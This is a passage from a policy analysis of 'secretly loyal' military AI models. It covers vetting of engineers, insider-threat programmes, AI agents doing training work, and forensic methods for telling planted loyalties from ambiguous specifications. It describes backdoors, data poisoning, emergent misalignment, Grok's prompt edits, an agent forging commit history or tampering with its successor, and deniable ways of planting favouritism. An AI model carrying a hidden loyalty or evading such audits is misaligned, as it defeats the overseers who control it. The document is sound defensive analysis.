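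Both laws also leave the decision to the head of the department, so they are of no use if the model's hidden loyalty is to that person.

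## Insider threat programmes and security clearances for AI engineers

The supply chain laws let a government shut out a whole vendor. A government can also vet the people who train a model, as it has done for decades with people who do secret work. But it built its clearance system mainly to protect secrets, and most of the people who could plant a hidden loyalty in a military model never go through it.

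### How American vetting works

Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for top-secret access, interview people who know the applicant. Between April and June 2026, investigations for the highest-risk jobs took 82 days on average, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of the workers the government vets can start sooner, after a partial check, although only about half of agencies had supplied figures.

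An official called an adjudicator then applies the thirteen guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4, 2017). They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The adjudicator weighs the applicant's whole life and resolves any doubt in favour of national security. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that no single issue disqualifies anyone automatically, although SEAD 4 bars people who currently use illegal drugs. The 2017 text is still in force, and the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals applied it in a case that began in March 2026.

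Until recently, investigators reinvestigated each clearance holder every few years. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 and only 100 a year later (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, ended them almost entirely. Under continuous vetting, which has replaced them, software regularly searches criminal, financial and other records and alerts security staff to anything new. In February 2026, DCSA extended one part of this system, an FBI service that reports new arrests, to more contractors (DCSA, 2026).

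According to *Federal Workforce*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the government has enrolled all its national security personnel in continuous vetting, but the number of alerts waiting for a full investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The Performance Accountability Council rates the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

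A companion directive, SEAD 3, also requires clearance holders to report certain things themselves, including foreign travel, close foreign contacts and worrying behaviour by colleagues. An adjudicator can hold a failure to report a foreign contact against a clearance holder even if the contact was harmless.

Security clearances and insider threat programmes work best on people whose disloyalty leaves signs elsewhere in their lives, such as unexplained money. An engineer could mislabel a few dozen pictures of tanks without travelling, borrowing money or committing an offence that a police database would record.

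Britain runs a similar system with several levels. Developed Vetting, the level for people with regular access to the most sensitive material, includes a long interview about the applicant's money, relationships and beliefs. The vetting officer also talks to people who know the applicant. A good interviewer might notice a grudge that doesn't appear in any records, but would have no reason to look at the training data the applicant had been handling.

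### What insider threat programmes add

In 2011, after an army analyst gave a huge number of secret files to WikiLeaks, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587. It required agencies that use classified computer networks to set up programmes to detect and prevent insider threats. A typical programme combines logs of what people do on those networks with information from personnel, security and counterintelligence offices. Companies that hold classified information must also run one.

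Insider threat programmes come closer than security clearances to catching someone in the act. An analyst might see that an engineer opened a training set outside their project or changed labels late at night. The Pentagon is building a platform to combine insider threat data with continuous vetting alerts, according to Biometric Update.

It is hard to know how well insider threat programmes work. Jaros and Roginski (2024), in the journal *Managing Insider Risk and Organizational Resilience*, write that the American defence community has suffered only a few high-impact insider events since 2011. Because such rare events are hard to predict, the programmes have mostly stopped trying to predict them and now concentrate on managing risk. The low count is weak evidence that the programmes work, because it would leave out any hidden loyalty that nobody had noticed.

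Jaros and Roginski also want programmes to look at faults in the organisation as well as the person, since removing an angry employee doesn't fix whatever made them angry. This advice suits AI companies because a grudge is one of the more likely motives for an engineer to tamper with a model.

### Who needs a clearance and who does not

An American clearance depends on whether someone needs to see secrets, and only loosely on how much harm they could do.

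| Person | Clearance needed? |
|---|---|
| Engineer who fine-tunes a model on classified data | Yes |
| Contractor who labels classified drone footage | Yes |
| Engineer who pretrains the commercial model underneath | Usually not |
| Contractor who grades that commercial model's answers | Usually not |
| Volunteer who writes public code that the model learns from | No |

The engineer in the third row may have more influence over the military version than anyone in the rows above, because that version starts from the weights the engineer helped train. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance allowed the company to hold classified information, but it did not mean the government had vetted everyone who had worked on Claude.

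SEAD 4 could already cover some AI engineers who have no access to classified information. It applies to anyone in a "sensitive position", meaning a job, within or in support of an agency, whose holder could do material harm to national security, with or without such access. Training a planning aid under a Pentagon contract seems to fit that definition. The definition is much harder to apply to someone who trained a general chatbot two years before the Pentagon bought it, since that person was not working for any agency at the time.

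Requiring security clearances for everyone would also force some of the labs' best people to leave, because the government normally gives clearances only to American citizens and the leading AI companies employ many foreigners. An American working for a domestic faction could still stay.

The insider risk from data labellers depends on how much of the data each one labels. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee thinks an attacker is unlikely to corrupt the crowd workers who rate a chatbot's answers, because they are anonymous and bribing them would leave a paper trail. That is persuasive when thousands of strangers each rate a few answers. But if five people label all of an army's footage of one type of vehicle, each controls a large share of what the recogniser learns about that vehicle, and an attacker would need to corrupt only a few of them.

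Nobody can vet the volunteers, since a company may not know their names. The Pentagon has had trouble checking even the people it pays directly. Citing an inspector general's findings, C4ISRNET (2026) reported that disclosures by Pentagon-funded academics went unchecked because the department had not asked for enough staff to oversee more than 27,000 research awards.

Vetting engineers also doesn't stop others from stealing their passwords. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a poisoned coding agent, Chinese intelligence gets in by tricking several pretraining engineers into giving up their login details, which could happen even if they all held top-secret clearances.

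### Loyalty to a faction at home

On paper, the first guideline covers an engineer working on the planning aid who wants the navy chief to run the country. It lists sympathy with people who would use illegal or unconstitutional means to overthrow or influence the government, or to stop officials from doing their jobs.

In practice, adjudicators have little evidence for judging allegiance. SEAD 4 acknowledges that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs such as support for sabotage or terrorism. A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs, whose office represents hundreds of clearance holders and applicants a year, had seen the government use the allegiance guideline only once. Henderson (2019) explains that most cases people would think of as disloyalty fall under foreign influence or foreign preference instead.

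Under those two guidelines, an adjudicator can check concrete facts, such as a brother in Shanghai, a second passport or a business abroad. Admiring an American admiral is legal and leaves no such evidence. Until an engineer loyal to the admiral talks about seizing power or breaks the law, an adjudicator cannot distinguish them from anyone who thinks the admiral would make a good president.

The security clearance guideline on information technology covers tampering with training data, because it lists "unauthorized modification" of a system or its data. An engineer could lose their clearance under this guideline, but only after somebody had found the poisoned data.

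Security clearances and insider threat programmes offer even less protection against a chief executive, who can authorise the training that plants a hidden loyalty. The head of a company with a facility clearance normally has to hold a personal clearance as well, so the executive would already have passed the vetting. The company's insider threat staff would also be investigating their own boss, who sets their budget.

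Requiring several people to approve each release is a more useful safeguard. Banerjee suggests that the approvers come from independent teams, that nobody be able to alter the record of approvals, and that safety staff be able to read every version of the system prompt. These measures would also help with quieter changes by junior staff, like the unauthorised edit to a system prompt that xAI blamed for some of its chatbot Grok's strange answers. At least one of the teams would have to answer to somebody outside the company, or the executive could replace everyone who refused to approve a release. For a military model, the army's own testers are the obvious choice for that team.

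SEAD 4, the US guidelines for deciding who gets a security clearance, does not apply to the president or vice president, so it offers no protection if one of them is the person the model is secretly loyal to.

### Two disloyal people among 2,000

Even a good screening test flags mostly loyal people when almost everyone it screens is loyal. Suppose 2,000 people can change a model's training and two of them are disloyal. A test catches 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. That accuracy would be impressive for any test of character, but on average the test would catch 1.6 of the two disloyal people and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 1,998.

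A flagged person has about a 1.6% chance of being disloyal, and the chance that at least one of the two disloyal engineers passes is 36%. If an investigator needed two weeks per person, clearing the 100 innocent engineers flagged in one round of testing would take about four years of work, and they would be under suspicion for part of that time.

The table compares this test with two alternatives, using equally invented figures.

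| Screening of 2,000 people, two of them disloyal | Disloyal people caught | Loyal people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| More cautious: catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| The first test, then a second, equally good one for those flagged | 1.3 | 5 | 20% |

The last row, where testing twice looks by far the best, assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An anxious engineer who fails one interview will probably fail the next. A second test is much more informative if it examines something else, such as the engineer's changes to the training data.

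Real tests may be less accurate than the invented one. When the US Energy Department used polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, a National Academies of Science study suggested that nearly one innocent worker in six could come under suspicion. At that rate, screening 2,000 innocent engineers would put more than 300 under suspicion. The department responded by planning to test about 4,500 workers instead of over 20,000, which would reduce the number of false alarms but not the share of innocent workers flagged.

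### The Pentagon's lie-detection research

The Pentagon has been looking for a better way to test trustworthiness. As of July 2026, it was preparing AI tools that would do this by analysing people's words, voices and faces, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026), which draws on declassified slides and earlier official statements. Critics told Sternstein that such tools lack scientific support and would compound errors.

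When Sternstein asked about these concerns, DCSA said its research on modernising the polygraph does not use chatbots, generative AI, or voice or facial expression analysis, though it will keep watching those technologies. It did not address another type of AI on the slides, which looks for "deceptive speech" patterns in what people say and write. According to Biometric Update, the agency's 2026 budget documents also describe research into detecting lies from eye movements, with no new money for it.

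The base-rate problem applies to all of these tools. Because so few engineers are traitors, a model that reads faces would have to wrongly flag far fewer than one innocent person in 100 before its warnings meant much on their own. Researchers would also struggle to measure its accuracy, because they have very few real traitors to test it on and would probably have to use volunteers who lie on request. An engineer who thinks helping the navy chief is patriotic might also sincerely deny ever having betrayed the country.

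SEAD 4 sensibly bars adjudicators from acting against anyone solely because of a polygraph's technical result, without other significant information. An expert interviewed in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs* (2026) said that people do not really fail a polygraph, because the examiner only records a "detection" or a "non-detection". If the Pentagon ever replaces the examiner with an AI model, it should keep SEAD 4's limit. It would also have another model whose training somebody could corrupt.

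### Two security incidents at AI companies

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say cameras recorded the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

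Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Prosecutors allege that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and baby son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

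Nobody has accused Alfozan of tampering with a model, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Ordinary security uncovered the device he allegedly hid. Staff noticed it, and cameras gave investigators a starting point. A clearance requirement would have kept him out of a cleared job because of his nationality, not because of anything an investigator had found.

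In an older case of a foreign state recruiting inside a technology company, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of passing private information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. A jury convicted one of them in 2022. A government that can recruit an employee to read users' data could probably also recruit one to change a model's training data, though the jobs are different.

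Vetting staff would not have prevented the October 2026 incident at Anthropic, which involved outsiders and no disloyalty by employees. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral disputes.

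### When agents do the training

Security vetting is designed for people, but AI agents now do much of the engineering work at the leading AI companies. An agent has no bank account, relatives or criminal record for an investigator to check, so the thirteen clearance guidelines are useless for judging it. The closest substitute is to audit the agent, which has the same weaknesses as other audits.

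AI agents reduce the number of people a plot needs. In Forethought's scenario, one chief executive gives the order. Banerjee adds that an agent that can tamper with its successor could do so without obviously implicating whoever corrupted the agent. A company could thoroughly vet 2,000 people and still depend on the honesty of the one who instructs the agents.

An insider who wants an AI agent to generate 60,000 poisoned conversations normally has to type a request, whereas two human conspirators can plan in person. The company's systems can record who typed the request, when, and what the agent did next, so investigators who later found a suspicious dataset could trace it back to that request.

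False alarms about logged tasks are also much easier to resolve than false alarms about people. Suppose 2,000 engineers each start 50 agent tasks a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. That makes 100 false alarms a day, as many as the loyalty test produced in a whole round. But at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take only about 17 hours, which is two or three people's daily work, and no engineer would lose access in the meantime.

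Transcripts of AI agents' work can't expose an insider unless someone reads them, and Anthropic's staff were reading only a tiny fraction of those its monitors flagged. An insider could also split the job of planting a loyalty into requests that each look harmless. An agent that was already disloyal would need no instruction, so reviewers would have to look for changes to the training data that nobody had asked for.

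Banerjee lists forging the history of code changes among the skills a disloyal agent would probably need, so the company should store the logs where neither the agents nor the executives can edit them. Banerjee thinks measures like these need little new research, and that the main obstacles are the engineering work and some lost productivity. An army could require such logs in any contract to fine-tune a model on its data, and keep its own copy, though the contract may come too late to cover the training of the underlying commercial model.

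## Telling tampering from an ambiguous specification

Logs can show who changed a model's training data, but not whether anybody wanted the model to behave as it does. Suppose a military uses an AI agent to schedule surveillance drones for the navy chief and the head of a regional command, who can both lawfully give it orders. When they ask for the same drone at the same time, the navy chief gets it eight times out of ten. Somebody may have planted a loyalty to the navy chief, or the people who wrote the agent's specification may never have said whose orders come first.

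### Five explanations for the same favouritism

Investigators should first check whether the pattern needs explaining. If the commanders have clashed only ten times, an impartial agent would have about a 5% chance of giving the navy chief the drones in eight or more of those clashes. The navy chief's requests may also have been more urgent. If neither chance nor urgency accounts for the pattern, there are five main explanations.

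| Explanation | What it predicts | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Planted loyalty | The agent favours the navy chief personally, even where a clear rule forbids it | The preference follows the chief's name, and ends after retraining without data that nobody can account for |
| Ambiguous specification | Favouritism only in conflicts that the rules leave open | One added sentence saying who has priority ends it |
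| Skewed training data | The agent favours the navy in general, most strongly where the data is most lopsided | Records show why the navy supplied most of the examples, and balanced data ends it |
| Unintended generalisation | The agent also behaves oddly in unrelated matters, or follows a rule of its own that nobody taught it | The behaviour returns after retraining on data that investigators have checked |
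| Changed instructions | Favouritism starts suddenly, although the weights are the same | Restoring the old instructions ends it |

These explanations can combine. If the specification leaves a conflict unresolved, a slight lean in the training data may decide nearly every case, although neither fault would have mattered much alone. An attacker can also cause several of these faults deliberately, such as by skewing the data or editing the instructions. Investigators can therefore use the model, its data and the logs to find what caused the favouritism, but they usually need evidence about people, such as messages or payments, to show that somebody intended it.

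### The Grok episodes of 2025

The closest public case is from July 2025, when Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. In *Grok* (2025), the independent AI researcher Simon Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched Musk's posts and answered "Israel".

Willison then checked Grok's instructions, which it repeats on request, and they did not mention Musk. When he asked whom *one should* support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok consulted a range of sources and wrote a long comparison. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, relied on the views of Musk, who owns the company that built it.

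xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction against the habit. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a note in the instructions also said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that xAI was working on a fix to the model itself. The innocent explanation fits the evidence well, since a competent saboteur would hardly plant a loyalty that appears in the model's visible reasoning and depends on the wording of the question. But only xAI could check the training data.

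The drone scheduler could go wrong in the same way. If its instructions mention that the navy paid for it, it might treat the navy chief's wishes as the best guide whenever the rules don't settle a conflict.

xAI blamed two earlier episodes on unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions. In February users noticed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

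In May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the reviews and monitor its answers around the clock, but did not name the person responsible or give a motive.

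On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*, xAI blamed an update to the software that feeds the chatbot. xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI's engineers tried removing parts of the instructions until they found three lines responsible, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend politically correct people.

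Investigators should use this test to check whether changed instructions are to blame, but outsiders could not have run it. Willison found that the offending line had never appeared in the instructions xAI published, so anyone comparing the published versions would have concluded that nothing relevant had changed. The instructions may not fully explain the behavior, since the programmer Ian Bicking pointed out that a similar edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism.

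Published instructions also don't always explain a change in a model's behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The company might have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs some other way.

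### Behaviour that nobody chose

Developers can change a model far more than they meant to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to these questions. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

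Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. They suspect the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the answers themselves.

An army could accidentally produce behavior that resembles a planted loyalty by fine-tuning a model on a carelessly written dataset. Investigators would have little reason to connect the behavior to the dataset, because the data would look nothing like the behavior it caused.

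Emergent misalignment is a poor explanation for an agent that only favours the navy chief, though. The misbehaviour in these experiments was scattered and served nobody in particular. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also notes this difference from hidden loyalties. If the drone scheduler also gave sailors dangerous medical advice, emergent misalignment would be a much better explanation. Even then, investigators could not rule out tampering, because a clumsily planted loyalty might also cause unrelated misbehaviour.

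A harmless case shows how long it can take to find the cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the company traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, because a reward signal in its training had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and staff who tested it noticed the same habit, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. An army's next model could likewise inherit the favouritism before investigators had explained it in the current one.

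### Dating the change

Access logs are usually the quickest evidence. xAI could date the May change to about 3:15 a.m. even though the person responsible had avoided review. If suspects cannot edit the logs, they are a reliable way to date changes to instructions and files. They are less reliable for identifying who made a change, because an intruder may have used an employee's password, and they contain little evidence of motive.

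Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Investigators can test these copies on the same conflicts between commanders to find when the favouritism began. If the favouritism never went away once it appeared, they would need to test only about six of 64 copies, halving the range each time. Betley and colleagues tested one model every 10 training steps and found that the versions trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps.

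Checkpoints work well for dating behaviour that shows up in every test, but the date a behaviour first appears can lead investigators to the wrong people. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, for example, was planted during pretraining but hardly showed until later training on clean data. An investigator who relied on the date alone would have blamed the team that supplied the clean data.

### Finding the examples responsible

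Once investigators know which stage of training to examine, they can look for the examples that taught the agent to favour the navy chief. The usual method compares gradients. An example's gradient is the small adjustment to the weights that training on it would cause. If that adjustment points in the same direction as the one that would make the agent favour the navy chief more, the example may have helped teach the preference.

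This is now fast enough for large fine-tuning datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. It also tests the method's accuracy by using it to link the insecure code from Betley's experiments to the harmful answers that followed. A random insecure example outranked a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a model based on Mistral and 60.4% of the time in a model based on Qwen. Guessing would give 50%. If the 86.5% rate held for the whole dataset, an average of about 127,000 clean examples would still rank above each poisoned one.

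*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that such scores pick out data that makes a model misbehave more. But the highest-ranked examples differed from model to model, and the researchers could not work out what made them influential. An investigator would struggle to explain to a court why such a list is reliable.

The results are worse for reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small model for replying to one nonsense word with another, then tried several methods of finding the rewarded answers. The methods did over four times better than chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps only by how much each one adjusted the model, without any information about the planted behaviour. The methods had identified when the model was learning but not which answers had taught it. Rankings of individual answers also changed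 from one run to the next.

Searching the training text can work better when the cause resembles the effect. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) start from one piece of malicious code that a model has written. A second AI model describes the flaw, a search finds training files with similar code, and the second model judges each one. In most tests they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and they report high accuracy against ten kinds of attack. The method would not help if the navy chief's advantage came from lists of numbers written by a biased model.

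All of these methods need the training data, which is unavailable for most open-weight models. Even when the data is available, an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part, as *ToxScreen* (2026) points out.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The strongest test of a suspected cause is to remove it and train again. *Concept Influence* (2026) checks its rankings of influential examples this way. In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment, removing the rewarded answers cut the planted behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three separate runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect, which rules out the smaller amount of training data as the cause.

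Investigators need to repeat the retraining several times, however, because a single run can be misleading. In Nautiyal's tests, three runs with identical settings produced the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of prompts. Investigators should also leave the rest of the dataset in place, because Clarke and colleagues found that the same examples can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another.

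An army can afford this kind of retraining for its own fine-tuning, but only the vendor could do it for pretraining, at great expense. Retraining can also show that certain records caused a behaviour without showing that anyone intended it. If removing 3,000 records of naval exercises ended the favouritism, somebody might have planted them, or the navy might have been the only service that kept good records.

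### Swapping the commanders

Swapping names, which helped Lamerton and Roger identify their model's real principal, takes less work and does not require access to the weights. Investigators can replay past conflicts, changing one detail at a time, and count how often each party gets the drone.

| What investigators change | What it suggests if the result changes too |
|---|---|
| The commanders' names, but not their posts | The agent favours a person |
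| Their posts, but not their names | The agent favours the office or the navy |
| Which request arrives first | The agent follows the earliest or latest order |
| The reasons given for each request | The navy chief had stronger claims |
| The rules, by adding a sentence that gives the regional commander priority | The specification had a gap |

With 400 conflicts in each version, an impartial agent would favour each commander between 45% and 55% of the time in about 19 out of 20 experiments, so a real preference of 80% would be obvious. This test is the most reliable one available for detecting favouritism that is always present. But a preference for a person does not prove tampering, since a famous admiral may appear more often in the training data. CrowdStrike likewise found a pattern in its test of DeepSeek but could not establish the cause.

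### How much one clue proves

Suppose investigators learn that somebody added data without approval the night before the favouritism began. They had thought that 1% of cases like this were tampering, and they judge the clue ten times as likely if somebody tampered with the agent as if nobody did.

Imagine 1,000 such cases, of which 10 involve tampering and 990 do not. If the clue turns up in half of the tampering cases and in 5% of the others, it will appear in 5 of the 10 and about 50 of the 990. Only 5 of those 55 cases, or about 9%, involve tampering. The general rule is that the odds before the clue, multiplied by how much likelier tampering makes it, give the odds afterwards:

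(1 / 99) × 10 = 10 / 99, which is a probability of 10 / 109, or 9.2%

| Probability of tampering beforehand | After evidence 10 times likelier under tampering | After evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

These figures are all invented. A low starting point seems reasonable because no real case of this kind is publicly known and accidental quirks are common. An army that had just caught an enemy agent at its vendor could sensibly start at 10%. A factor of ten seems fair for an unapproved change, since engineers sometimes skip approval for ordinary reasons, as an xAI employee apparently did in February 2025.

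Investigators can multiply the factors for several clues only if the clues are independent. A checkpoint showing that the favouritism began on the night of the unapproved change would strengthen the case that the change caused the favouritism, but would reveal little about why somebody made the change.

### Deniability and false accusation

A 9% chance of tampering is enough to justify taking the agent out of service but much too low to justify accusing anyone. If leaving a disloyal agent in place for a week would do 20 times as much harm as restoring the previous version, restoring it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. A ministry that accused an engineer at 9% would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Its other engineers might then start hiding their mistakes, which would make the next investigation harder. An enemy could also use a stolen password to frame an innocent engineer.

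Denials are weak evidence too, because a guilty developer and an innocent one would say much the same thing. In November 2025 Grok began telling users of the social network X that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" but did not explain how straightforward questions could be adversarial, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

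The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the private version of Grok said James had the better physique when asked the same question. This suggests the difference came from how xAI ran Grok on X, but the published instructions didn't clearly explain it, and outsiders couldn't investigate further.

A careful saboteur would use vague wording instead of making unapproved changes. An engineer loyal to the navy chief could write that the drone scheduler must obey "the responsible commander", knowing that the phrase fits both commanders. The engineer could then supply training examples in which the responsible commander is always the navy chief. Each example would be lawful and pass review. Even if investigators proved that the examples caused the favouritism, the engineer could still call it an oversight.

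The best evidence against such an engineer would probably be old drafts and review comments, especially if a colleague had pointed out the gap and the engineer had argued against closing it. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply chain law may allow a government to exclude a vendor without proving a motive, but convicting the engineer would normally require proof of intent.

### A written order of precedence

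A military can remove much of this doubt in advance by writing down whose orders take priority when they conflict. For the drone scheduler, the rule might be that the regional commander's requests come first inside the region and the navy chief's come first at sea, but search and rescue always comes before both.

A clear rule makes the same behaviour much stronger evidence of tampering. Suppose that, under vague rules, 30% of untampered agents would come to favour one commander this strongly, compared with 90% of tampered ones. Seeing the favouritism would then raise the estimated probability of tampering from 1% to only about 3%. If a clear rule reduced the share of untampered agents showing this favouritism to 3%, the estimate would rise to 23% instead. A clear rule would also help an engineer who had made an honest mistake, because testers could check the agent's behaviour against the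 rule and catch the mistake before deployment.

The two commands should agree on the rule themselves, and an office outside both should keep the signed text, every later version, and a set of conflicts for testing, along with the correct answer to each. If the vendor kept the only copy, it could change the rule and the record together.

The rule also has to cover more than the last incident. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to draw its answers from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Grok had a similar instruction in November, when it was praising Musk on X, but that instruction was about not adopting Musk's opinions and did not mention flattering him.

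No list of conflicts will be complete, so the rule needs a default for those it does not settle. For example, the scheduler could leave the drone on its current task and refer both orders to a named duty officer. A scheduler that chose between the commanders anyway would be breaking a written rule, so ambiguous wording could not explain its choice.
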